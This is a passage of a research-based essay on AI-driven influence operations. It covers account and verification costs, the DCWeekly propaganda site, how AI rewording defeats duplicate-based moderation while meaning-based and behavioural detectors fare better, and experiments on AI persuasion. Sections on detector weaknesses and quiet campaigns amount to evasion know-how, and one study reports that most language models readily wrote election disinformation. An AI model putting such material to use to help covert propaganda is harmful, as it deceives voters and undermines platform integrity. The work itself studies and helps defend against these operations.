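Posting requires an account, and most platforms will open one only after sending a code to a phone number. Vendors sell access to these codes in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes a research team's index of their prices for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price of one verification was $0.26 for the United States, $0.10 for Britain and $4.93 for Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification. The world average was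 about $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and $1 for WhatsApp.

Paying a provider to verify a fake account doesn't always work. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, it succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large provider and over 90 percent with another. Much of the difference depended on whether the provider used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise.

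Suppose each account in the invented example lasts for ten posts before the platform removes it, so 10,000 posts need 1,000 accounts. At the average US price, those accounts cost $260, or about $1,240 if only 21 percent of the purchases work. That is a minor expense when people write the posts for $20,000, but almost the whole bill when unchecked AI text costs $10. Switching to AI still cuts the total by at least 94 percent. How long accounts survive depends on how well platforms detect them. If each lasted for only one post, the accounts would cost ten times as much.

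Haugen's "super, super cheap" is fair for an operation that only needs thousands of throwaway accounts to post messages, but new accounts have no followers. The Russian agency began its American project in 2014, and many of its groups had hundreds of thousands of followers by 2016, after two years of paid work by a large staff. Musser noted that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing the content, and the price of a verification code doesn't include that maintenance.

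According to an earlier study cited by the Cambridge team, operators can buy about 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical post for ten euros. These may make the post look popular or raise its ranking, but they don't come from real readers. The team also found that prices for Telegram and WhatsApp accounts rose by an average of 12 and 15 percent respectively in the month before national elections, probably because of extra demand. Increases of that size would not deter an operator with a budget.

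The limit on savings can be put as a simple product:

saving on the whole operation = content's share of the budget × reduction in the cost of content

If content makes up 30 percent of an operation's budget, free content would save 30 percent. In the example where a person checks every draft, content costs fall by 73 percent, which lowers the total by 22 percent. A 30 percent saving would reduce the Russian agency's $12 million budget to $8.4 million. The 30 percent share is an assumption because the court filings don't separate writers from other staff, but the 2014 report suggests that wages for all staff made up about half the budget.

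This calculation suits an existing organisation that keeps its structure and uses AI only for the writing. It understates the savings for someone starting from nothing. The agency paid for rent, utilities, furniture, garbage disposal, managers and a finance department because hundreds of people came to an office every day. Two people with AI agents need hardly any of this. They would still have to pay for accounts, proxies and whatever it takes to win real followers, and their operation would be smaller and probably clumsier than the agency's.

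### A propaganda site before and after AI

Field evidence on costs is scarce because operators don't publish what they spend. The best evidence so far comes from DCWeekly, a Russian operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Generative Propaganda*, which is unrelated to the work of the same title on deceptive deepfakes discussed earlier.

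The researchers collected nearly everything the site had published before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November of that year. Until 20 September, the site copied articles word for word from a few partisan sources, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and changed little except the name of the source. From that date, its articles had new wording but still matched other outlets' stories in their facts, quotations and pictures. One article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Because the switch was sudden, the researchers could compare the site shortly before and after it.

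The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had been unusually quiet in the two months before the switch, so the baseline is the busier period before that, which makes the estimate more conservative. The articles also covered a wider range of subjects, with more on guns, crime and international news.

If the operators' budget stayed the same, the cost of an article fell by 58 percent, not far from Musser's predictions. But Wack and colleagues don't know what the site cost to run, and they can't rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, changed at the same time. They also studied only one site and had no similar site without AI to compare it with.

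The 2.4 figure is also hard to treat as a saving on writers, because before September the site copied its stories, which was almost free and required no writers. AI replaced that copying and probably increased the supply of usable material. Copying only works if the original already has the right slant, whereas a model can rewrite a Fox News report or an article in Russian to give it one. The operators also had AI score stories for importance, presumably to help choose which to use, so it did some of an editor's work too.

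Most of these articles served to make the site look like a working newspaper, so that it could pass off a smaller number of invented stories, more than a dozen, as news. One of them, that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users and some members of Congress. Here AI mainly lowered the cost of disguising the site, which models of writing costs leave out. Soon after the BBC's report, the operators had several similar sites running.

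The operators evidently didn't pay anyone to read the articles carefully. Some were published with the model's own notes attached, including one explaining that the text favoured Republicans and Trump and put Democrats and Biden in a negative light. A proofreader would have caught that in seconds. From the notes, researchers learned when the site had adopted AI and what instructions it had given the model, so skipping the check had a drawback, though evidently one the operators could accept.

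More output did not make the articles less convincing. The researchers showed a sample of American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch to GPT-3 and ten from after it, and analysed 880 responses. Readers agreed more with an article's main claim after reading it, in both periods. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The older articles were copied from professional partisan outlets, so this was a fairly demanding comparison for GPT-3.

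Haugen is right about the cost of content and of crude operations, where AI can save more than 90 percent. She overstates the saving if she means an operation like the Russian agency's in 2016, which had real followers and years of preparation. The evidence suggests that AI would cut the cost of such an operation substantially, perhaps by a quarter to a half if the organisation stayed as it was, so a $12 million operation would still cost about $6 million to $9 million. A newcomer who replaced most of the staff with AI agents might save much more, but nobody has published the accounts of such an operation.

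### Better than in 2016?

For *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025), Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues asked 13 models to write the false news articles, account profiles, posts and replies that an influence operation would need in a British election. Most models complied without being tricked into it. The few that refused also refused harmless questions about elections.

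In experiments with 2,340 participants, people failed to recognise AI-written material more than half the time for almost every model tested that was released since 2022. Material from two models passed as human more often than material written by people. Foreign operators have often struggled to sound local, but the results held even for very local falsehoods, such as a false claim that one area's voting date had changed. The newest model in the study dates from April 2024, and models available in 2026 are unlikely to do worse.

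Text can pass for human-written without being better than what hired native writers could produce in 2016. At DCWeekly, the AI articles persuaded readers about as well as the copied ones. An experiment summarised by Stanford HAI similarly found GPT-3's articles nearly as persuasive as real covert propaganda. So AI has improved the worst text, though not obviously the best. Musser points out that stilted English, mistranslated idioms and identical pasted messages have often exposed operations, and a language model makes such mistakes far less often. An operator with poor English therefore gains a lot, while one who could already hire fluent writers gains mostly speed.

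Haugen's phrase "impossible in 2016" is more accurate for pictures. Epoch AI reported in December 2026 that American adults correctly identified AI-generated images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71 percent of the time, but only 54 percent of the time, close to chance, for models released since 2025. In 2016, making a convincing photograph of an event that never happened required a skilled person with editing software and suitable source pictures. An operator can now generate a hundred in an afternoon, each showing the event from a different angle.

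## Whether many versions of one message get past moderation

A hundred versions of a message help an operator only if a platform leaves some of them up and people see them. When Haugen says that "some of them are going to get through," she treats each version as a new attempt to pass the filter. That is largely true when filters compare wording, but much less so when they compare meaning or when investigators watch accounts instead of posts.

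### How platforms find posts

The simplest method is a list of known items. When moderators remove a text, picture or link, software computes a short code from it and blocks anything that produces the same code. Changing one word of a text changes its code.

Near-duplicate detection can match texts that differ slightly. Software splits each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and measures the share of runs that two texts have in common. A copy with a new opening line still shares most of its runs with the original, but a thorough rewrite shares hardly any.

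Other software compares meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, sometimes across languages. Fact-checkers use such models for claim matching, to find out whether somebody has already checked a claim. Classifiers also respond largely to meaning, although they are also influenced by patterns of wording in the posts they were trained on.

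Users report posts too, and human reviewers decide the difficult cases. Finally, investigators look for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, using evidence about the accounts.

| Method | What it examines | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Matching known items | Exact text, picture or link | Defeats it for text |
| Near-duplicate detection | Shared runs of words | Weakens it badly |
| Comparison of meaning | What a text says | Small if the message stays the same |
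| Classifiers | How likely a post is to break a rule | Varies between classifiers |
| User reports and human review | A person's reading of the post | Small for each post, but there are more posts to read |
| Detection of coordinated inauthentic behaviour | Logins, devices, timing, ties between accounts | Removes repeated text as a clue and leaves the rest |

Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, told PolitiFact that platforms had found earlier influence networks through their repetitive messages, and that operators using AI tools no longer have to rely on one set of messages.

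### The arithmetic of "some of them"

Suppose a filter misses 2 percent of the versions it checks, and its verdict on one version has no bearing on its verdict on the next. The chance that at least one of 100 versions survives is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

Haugen can be right that some versions of a message get past moderation even if the filter catches 98 percent of what it should, though only about two of every 100 versions would be expected to get through.

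This calculation assumes that the verdicts are independent, but a filter that classifies messages by meaning will tend to give every version of a message the same verdict. In the extreme case, it either blocks all 100 versions or lets all 100 through. The chance that at least one version gets through then falls to 2 percent, however many the operator posts.

| Versions posted | At least one survives (independent verdicts) | At least one survives (identical verdicts) | Expected survivors in both cases |
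|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 18% | 2% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 87% | 2% | 2 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 2% | 20 |

The last column is the same in both cases because a filter that gives every version the same verdict occasionally lets them all through. The operator does equally well on average, but usually none of his versions get through. Changing the message would help him more than rewording it.

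Real filters fall somewhere between these extremes. The verdicts on different versions also become more alike after the first check. If users report one version and investigators trace its account to the rest of the network, the platform can remove other versions that had passed the filter.

### How well detectors recognise AI rewrites

Platforms publish little about their own filters, so the available error rates come from researchers testing similar methods on public data.

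In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested a near-duplicate detector on 200 news articles. They first edited the articles as newspapers edit agency copy, removing the credit, the opening line and the last 30 percent. The detector linked 92 percent of these copies to their originals. Then they had three AI models rewrite the same articles, and the detector linked none of the 200 rewrites from any model. The edited copies typically overlapped with the originals by 81 percent, and the rewrites by 4 to 6 percent.

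They also applied Haugen's arithmetic to the error rate they measured. A detector that misses 8 percent of lightly edited copies has a 57 percent chance of missing at least one of ten such copies.

A different test, which counts how many names, dates and numbers are new, closed most of the gap. A rewrite usually keeps these details from the original, whereas a reporter who covers the same event independently adds new ones. The test caught 81 to 91 percent of the rewrites, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent articles. The share caught fell to 74 percent when a model adapted its rewrites to this kind of test. These are good results for news articles, but a 30-word post may contain only one or two names, which leaves much less to compare.

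Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, used material closer to social media. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the wars in Gaza and Iran, and added fictional campaigns written by AI so that they knew which channels a detector should find. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

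Detectors that looked for identical text found copied campaigns perfectly but scored 0.36 to 0.53 when each channel posted its own paraphrase. A detector based on word overlap scored 0.86 to 0.93 on paraphrased campaigns about named subjects. It did much better than the one Metales and colleagues tested, probably because it gave extra weight to rare words, such as names, and didn't need whole runs of words to match. It did worse on small campaigns and on stories without distinctive names. A detector that compared meaning scored 1.00 on every campaign whose channels each posted four campaign messages a day, including campaigns that mixed English and Russian.

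The detector had much more trouble with quiet campaigns. When each channel posted one campaign message a day about a vague subject, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the campaign. To catch 80 percent of the campaign's channels in the hardest case, the detector also had to flag about 17 percent of the ordinary ones. It wrongly flagged 30 percent of the "alternative geopolitics" channels and none of the Israeli ones, though there were only eight Israeli channels. A platform that acted on such results would treat some political communities much more harshly than others.

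An operator who stays that quiet gives up most of the volume that AI makes affordable. But campaigns may become harder to pick out as more ordinary users write with AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested campaigns in a simulated Telegram where AI also wrote the ordinary channels. All their detectors failed, because the simulated channels resembled each other about 40 times as closely as real ones do. One model wrote everything in that simulation, so the effect on a real platform would be smaller.

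Rewording hardly hides a claim that has already been fact-checked. Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, matched altered tweets against two collections of 14,231 and 59,951 fact-checks. When a second model re-sorted the first one's results, AI rewriting generally changed the score for finding the right fact-check by less than five points out of 100, and sometimes raised it. A rewrite can turn a messy tweet into a clear sentence, which is easier to match. Some other changes that ordinary users make had a much larger effect, such as putting a claim in capital letters, which lowered one model's score by about 25 points. AI rewriting was more of a problem for the plagiarism detectors in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (2025), which also compared meaning but found up to 20 percent less of the altered material.

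Some stories can't be told without a particular word, however they are reworded. The Clemson researchers whom Jackson and Hendrix interviewed tracked 11 invented stories about President Zelensky's extravagance by counting posts on X that contained his name and a word such as "Cartier". Almost nobody had used the two together before the Russian operation did, and nobody could repeat the jewellery story without using both. This method works only after someone has noticed the story, and by then it may have spread.

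The trick Haugen describes therefore works very well against software that looks for repeated wording. Once a platform knows the message and compares meanings, the operator's chances are probably closer to the identical-verdict column of the table than to 87 percent. New messages and quiet campaigns are harder to catch, but the number of versions has little to do with that.

### AI as the moderator

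Platforms can also give a language model their rules and have it read every post. Reading posts would then be about as cheap as writing them, which would remove much of the operator's cost advantage. At GPT-6 Luna's list price, checking 100 million posts a day, with 1,000 tokens of rules attached to each, would cost roughly $11,000 a day, which a large platform could easily afford.

Accuracy is the bigger obstacle. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested classifiers and GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since superseded, on tweets in several languages. In every language, fully automated moderation would have either deleted a lot of harmless material or missed a substantial share of the hate speech.

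Forbidden posts are rare, which explains much of this. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers read a random sample of posts from the social network Bluesky and judged only 2.7 percent unsafe. Suppose a model catches 95 percent of unsafe posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch about 256 of the 270 unsafe ones but also flag about 486 safe ones. Nearly two thirds of its deletions would be mistakes. The same researchers judged that 83.7 percent of the posts Bluesky's moderators had acted on were unsafe, so the existing system made far fewer mistakes of this kind, though it left harmful posts up.

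Software is better at ranking posts for human review than at deciding which ones are hateful. In the hate speech study, the classifiers generally ranked hateful tweets near the top even when they couldn't cleanly separate them from other tweets. The researchers simulated a system in which human reviewers started at the top of a ranking based partly on how much engagement each tweet drew in its first ten minutes. About 1,000 reviewers were enough to prevent much of the exposure to hateful German tweets, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many. Under such a system, a hundred variants that nobody reads would rank near the bottom, and leaving them unreviewed would do little harm.

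Moderating political propaganda is only partly like moderating hate speech, because propaganda often sounds civil. A moderator has to know what happened to judge a false story about a candidate. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that language models rely on past language and miss how people use words now, so people must stay involved. Access to current news would help a model check facts, but it would help less with a joke or code word that a community invented last week.

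It is also unclear whether text is harder to moderate just because AI wrote it. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), hate speech detectors did considerably worse on human writing than on AI writing. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on human writing often misjudge toxic text from language models. The results probably depend on each detector's training data, and they give an operator no general reason to expect AI text to get past moderation.

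### What a surviving post costs and who sees it

A post that gets past moderation may still go unread. In 2022, Twitter gave outside researchers data on six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that had targeted that year's US midterms. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* reports that the networks had posted 705,864 tweets before Twitter removed them, and that 592,333 of those (84 percent) received no likes. Some people may have read those tweets without liking them, but some of the likes on the remaining tweets may have come from the networks' own accounts.

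The most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements. An operator may be hoping for one such success among thousands of failures. More versions give him more chances, but only if his accounts last long enough to post them.

Suppose every removal costs him an account worth $0.50, somewhat more than the average price of a US verification code. If a share *s* of his posts survives, the accounts he loses for each surviving post cost

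$0.50 × (1 − *s*) / *s*

If accounts cost $0.50 each and only 2 percent of posts stay up, an operator loses 49 accounts, or about $25, for every post that survives, compared with one account if half stay up. If 84 percent of the surviving posts then get no likes, as in 2022, each post that gets any likes costs about $150 at the 2 percent survival rate and $3 at the 50 percent rate.

Rewording is therefore worthwhile where enforcement is weak or accounts are cheap. A government might be willing to spend $150 on a post that people noticed, but to get 1,000 such posts at a 2 percent survival rate, it would lose about 300,000 accounts, and each lost account would give investigators something to study. Accounts with real followers are far more expensive to replace. The operator loses less if a platform deletes the post but leaves the account alone.

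### Networks that platforms find by their behaviour

Platforms can reply to Haugen that they don't need to recognise the posts to find an influence operation, because they can also examine the accounts. DiResta lists what platforms can see that outsiders can't: internet addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts. These stay the same when a language model rewrites a post.

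X reported an apparent example on 27 August 2026. The company said on its Global Government Affairs account that its safety team had found "a bot farm of approximately 200,000 accounts" while investigating suspected Chinese influence operations (quoted in Fox Business, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). Of those accounts, 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy, claiming for instance that data centres were raising household electricity prices.

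News reports and politicians soon described this as the removal of a 200,000-account network, but X was vaguer. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported that it was unclear what X had done or would do with the accounts. According to DiResta, X only implied that it had taken them down and did not explain what the other 199,800 were doing. Darren Linvill of Clemson reconstructed some of the activity and found that the network had essentially no audience. DiResta also notes that OpenAI had exposed what looks like part of the network nearly three months earlier.

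The case shows that a platform can find a very large network, but not how quickly it can do so or whether it detected this one through its behaviour. It is also poor evidence that AI-written variants were reaching Americans, since only one account in a thousand was posting about the subject that made the news.

Other companies give firmer accounts of removals. In the second quarter of 2026, Google terminated 1,763 YouTube channels in a coordinated network linked to China (Google, 2026). Meta says it finds AI in virtually every influence network it disrupts, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). Using AI didn't prevent Meta from catching those networks, but Meta can't count the ones it missed. X told British MPs that it had suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for manipulation and spam (Cluley, 2026, *Twitter suspended 800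 million accounts last year*), yet manipulation remained common there.

Research supports the idea that behaviour can be used to detect operators, at least known ones. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) studied 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency. It compared classifiers based on what users wrote with classifiers based only on what they did, such as starting a thread or replying to someone. Both were measured by F1, a score that falls when a classifier misses accounts it should catch or flags ones it shouldn't. The behavioural classifiers scored up to 94.9 percent and the text classifiers 91.2 percent. After a user's first three actions, the gap was wider, at 91.4 against 74.2 percent. The Russian accounts often started several threads in quick succession, while new ordinary users tended to join existing discussions.

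Those accounts date from 2015 to 2018, and people ran them on a schedule. AI agents with the varied habits that Schroeder and colleagues describe might leave a fainter pattern. Even without AI, detectors do poorly on operators missing from their training data. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used data from 20 Twitter campaigns to train detectors on the text of posts, the way they spread, or both. The detectors scored 0.84 to 0.92 (out of 1) when tested on the same state they were trained on, but only 0.52 to 0.55 on a different one. None of the operators was responding to these detectors, so the drop came from differences between campaigns.

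A detector that Tian and Rizoiu trained against simulated operators did better, scoring 0.81 on actors that weren't in its training data. They also found that a simulated operator became easier to catch when it learned to seek engagement, because it drifted towards the fast, emotional retweeting typical of campaigns that Twitter had removed. Operators thus face some trade-off between being popular and staying hidden, though not a strict one, since an operator first trained to seek engagement kept its lead in engagement after learning to evade the detector.

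### Weaker enforcement

Good detection tools help little if a platform chooses not to use them or act on what they find, and several platforms have reduced their enforcement around elections. Gross (2025) reports in *Midterm elections will likely see increased effects of misinformation* that Meta and X began to allow political advertisements denying the result of the 2020 election in 2023. X and YouTube cut back on flagging misinformation, and Meta ended US fact-checking in 2025. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Gross that many platforms feared being accused of influencing the election if they challenged false posts.

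These decisions affect the survival rate more than rewording does. If a platform no longer acts against a false claim, every version of it stays up, including plain copies. The end of fact-checking also weakens a method that works well on AI rewrites. Magomere and colleagues' software can match a reworded claim to an existing fact-check, but that helps only if someone has written the fact-check and the platform acts on the match.

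Platforms also cooperate less than they used to. According to press reports that DiResta cites, X had largely withdrawn by early 2024 from arrangements for sharing information about influence networks with other companies. Her former group, the Stanford Internet Observatory, found dozens of accounts still active on X that Meta had already identified as part of such networks, 81 of them linked to China. An operator who loses accounts on one platform can continue spreading the same message on another without rewording it.

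The companies have mostly stopped judging whether political posts are true, but Meta and Google still remove covert networks, and X at least still investigates them. Haugen's warning has become more relevant to false claims by people who post openly or in small numbers. Its relevance to large foreign networks has changed less, because platforms still have reason to remove their accounts.

### What Community Notes can correct

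X relies heavily on Community Notes, in which users write short notes correcting posts and other users rate the notes. A note appears on a post only if enough raters with differing perspectives agree that it is fair and accurate. Meta chose a similar system to replace its US fact-checkers.

Before the midterms, DiResta built an AI program that writes such notes. It looks for posts about US elections on which users have requested a note, searches for evidence and drafts a correction, using several models that check each other's work. She approves each draft before submitting it for rating. A note belongs to a particular post, so a hundred versions of a rumour may need many notes. In principle, the program could help corrections keep up with these versions, because it can write notes faster than volunteers can.

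DiResta (2026) explains in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that the writing turned out to be easier than checking claims. Even simple claims, such as those about polling hours or identification rules, can be hard to check because many state and local government websites block automated visitors. Officials also post explanations on social media, where her program often can't read them, so it has to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to publish the same information. Rumours about a suspicious video or a box of discarded ballots are even harder to check, because somebody has to find out what happened, and the officials who know are busy on election day.

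Raters can also fail to agree on an accurate note. During the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, influencers claimed that changing totals on the Associated Press website showed fraud against the candidate Spencer Pratt, and Elon Musk helped spread the claim. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed it, and fact-checkers quickly published articles. People and AI programs both submitted notes, but none gained enough support from raters on both sides to appear.

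DiResta still supports the system, because a correction from fellow users may persuade people who distrust officials and professional fact-checkers. That advantage comes from the requirement for broad agreement, which also blocks notes on the most partisan rumours. The system is also less independent of X than it looks, because X runs the six AI writers that dominate the program.

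## What AI propaganda does to its audience

If a post survives moderation, people may see it, believe it, vote differently because of it, or talk about its subject without believing it. Each of these outcomes needs its own evidence, because a story can reach millions of people who don't believe it, and those who do may not change their vote.

View counts are limited evidence of how propaganda affects its audience, though they are the easiest evidence to find. According to EDMO's *Storm-1516*, a profile by a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, false stories from the Russian campaign of that name have reached millions of views in several countries. We can't tell from such a total how many different people saw the stories, or how many of them already agreed.

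### What Americans saw in 2016

The best evidence on who sees covert propaganda concerns the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combined a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users with the tweets that could have appeared in their feeds. The polling firm YouGov questioned the users in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion tweets from the accounts these users followed and identified those from accounts Twitter later linked to foreign campaigns.

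They estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post. But 10 percent of respondents had 98 percent of the Russian posts in their feeds, and the top 1 percent had 70 percent, the figure Schroeder and colleagues cite. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent had none. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the operation mostly reached people who were likely to vote for Trump anyway.

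Eady and colleagues compared each person's views in April with their views just before the election. People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move towards Trump on eight policy issues or come to see the candidates as further apart. For 17 of 18 such outcomes, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. They estimated a shift in votes of 0.18 points away from Trump, with a 90 percent interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

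They compare this range with Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, which they call his narrowest, although he won Michigan by only about 0.2. A fair comparison also has to account for Twitter's reach, which was only about a fifth of American adults. If 0.78 percent of Twitter users had switched from Clinton to Trump, his lead would have grown by 1.56 points among Twitter users and by roughly 0.3 points in the whole electorate. That might have decided Michigan, but Clinton also needed Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and Trump won each by more than 0.7 points.

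The researchers couldn't tell which tweets people read. Users weren't assigned Russian posts at random, so some other difference between those who got many and those who got few could be hiding an effect. The researchers also left out other platforms, images and videos, and the hacking of emails. They suggest that the operation's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded, which gave them a reason to distrust the election result.

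### Whether AI-written propaganda persuades

In an experiment, researchers can make sure that people read the text. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) showed articles to 8,221 American adults in December 2021. Six of the articles came from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia. GPT-3 wrote 18 more on the same topics, prompted with a sentence or two from each original and, as models of style, three unrelated propaganda articles.

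Among people who had not read an article, 24.4 percent agreed with its main claim, for instance that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Agreement was 47.4 percent among people who read the real propaganda and 43.5 percent among those who read GPT-3's version. When the researchers left out two GPT-3 articles that had missed the point, agreement with GPT-3's version rose to 45.6 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the result for the real propaganda.

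These effects are large, but most respondents had probably never thought about Saudi Arabia and the wall before, and they answered right after reading. Someone can accept an unfamiliar claim without changing their mind about a candidate. Each person also read only one article on a topic. Goldstein and colleagues note that a propagandist could use AI to send people many differently worded articles making the same point, but they didn't test this.

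Later experiments tried to change opinions on current political issues, mostly through conversation. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 issues. Some participants talked with a model that argued for a position, and others read a 200-word persuasive text. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The text moved ratings by about 7 points and conversation moved them by about 10. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants kept 36 to 42 percent of the change.

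Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points on average, which weakens the worry about an operator who rewrites one message for fifty different groups. But an operator doesn't need an expensive model to be persuasive. With extra training, a small open model went from about 6 points to 9, matching the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, AI moved agreement by about 13 points. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved it by 8.3 points, although they had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Members of the public moved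 it by 4.7 points.

AI's advantage came from how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were associated with about the same amount of persuasion.

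An operator who runs false personas would have to make them write at a human pace, because a supposed neighbour who replies with 300 words in under a second is obviously a machine. Participants rated the slower AI as more human. A persona limited in this way will probably persuade about as well as a skilled person does. But the operator could run thousands of these personas, and he could never have hired that many skilled debaters.

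In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again. AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an estimated 0.4, and the true effect could be zero.

### A paid conversation and a passing post

Participants in the 2026 experiments had agreed to take part, earned about £12 an hour, had to exchange at least two messages, and typically stayed for 14 minutes. Someone scrolling past a post may look at it for a second or two. They also see posts from the other side, whereas participants heard only one side of the argument before they answered.

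A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose a short text moves the people who read it by 7 points, as in the 2025 experiments, but only 2 percent of the people who have it in their feeds read it through. The average shift among all of them is then

7 × 0.02 = 0.14 points

If a text's effect fades as fast as a conversation's did, about 0.05 points remain after a month. Doubling the number of readers would help the operator exactly as much as doubling the text's persuasiveness. But the number of readers varies far more from post to post than persuasiveness does, as Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 paper, so reach usually matters more.

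Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, also expect little lasting change in public opinion. They predict that most people will keep consuming little political news however widely AI spreads, and that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. Their forecast is consistent with the argument that attention is scarce, but doesn't confirm it.

The experiments would be a better guide if many voters chose to talk to persuasive AI. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics. According to reports cited in the 2026 paper, political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. It is unclear how many people keep answering, or for how long.

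None of these experiments measured votes. The closest one tested real behaviour by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence. The researchers could not detect either effect on a new donation four and a half months later. Persuading someone to give a few pence to a popular charity is also much easier than persuading them to vote for the other party.

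### Changing the subject

An operation may instead aim at agenda-setting, which means changing which subjects people pay attention to, whether or not their opinions change. In *State-sponsored agenda setting* (PNAS, 2026), Warren, Linvill and Saucier measured how well the Storm-1516 campaign does this. Warren and Linvill are the Clemson professors Dean Jackson interviewed for Tech Policy Press. Storm-1516 has been running since 2023 and probably includes former employees of the Internet Research Agency, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026).

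The campaign's method is known as narrative laundering. Its operators invent a story, post it online and pay influencers to share it, until ordinary users repeat it without knowing where it came from. French government investigators studied 77 of the campaign's stories and found no widespread use of bots or coordinated fake accounts to spread them.

The campaign released its 11 stories about the extravagance of President Zelensky and his wife between July 2023 and December 2024. Besides the Cartier jewellery, the couple had supposedly bought yachts, a French vineyard and a Bugatti. Warren and colleagues worked out what share of the posts on X about the couple contained each story's telltale words. They did this for the week of release, the four weeks before it and the four weeks after. They made the same comparison for Google searches worldwide. To measure talk of corruption in general, they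 had an AI model classify a random sample of 40,000 posts about the couple. For each measure they then estimated

share in week *j* = usual share for that story + change in week *j* + error

The first row of the table shows the usual share, which is the average over the four weeks before release. The rows below show the changes in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

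| Week | Posts with the story's keywords | Posts implying corruption | Searches with the story's keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Week of release | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| 1 week later | +0.9 | −0.6* | +2.5 |
| 2 weeks later | +1.6* | −0.6* | +0.8 |
| 3 weeks later | +0.3* | +2.0* | +0.4* |
| 4 weeks later | +0.3* | +0.7* | +0.3* |

X users posted about the couple roughly 75,000 times a day, so 7.6 percent would be about 40,000 posts in an average week. Linvill told Jackson that any marketing company would celebrate a share like that.

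The evidence that the campaign caused the first jump is strong, because the keywords were almost absent beforehand and a coincidence would have had to happen 11 times in the right week. The evidence for the rise in talk of corruption is weaker. The operators choose their dates and may prefer weeks when Ukrainian corruption is already in the news, and the model that classified the posts identified only 58 percent of the ones that human readers thought implied corruption. If the rise is real, the stories added to the accusations against Zelensky instead of just replacing others. Researchers may also have overlooked stories that failed to spread, which would make the campaign look more successful than it was.

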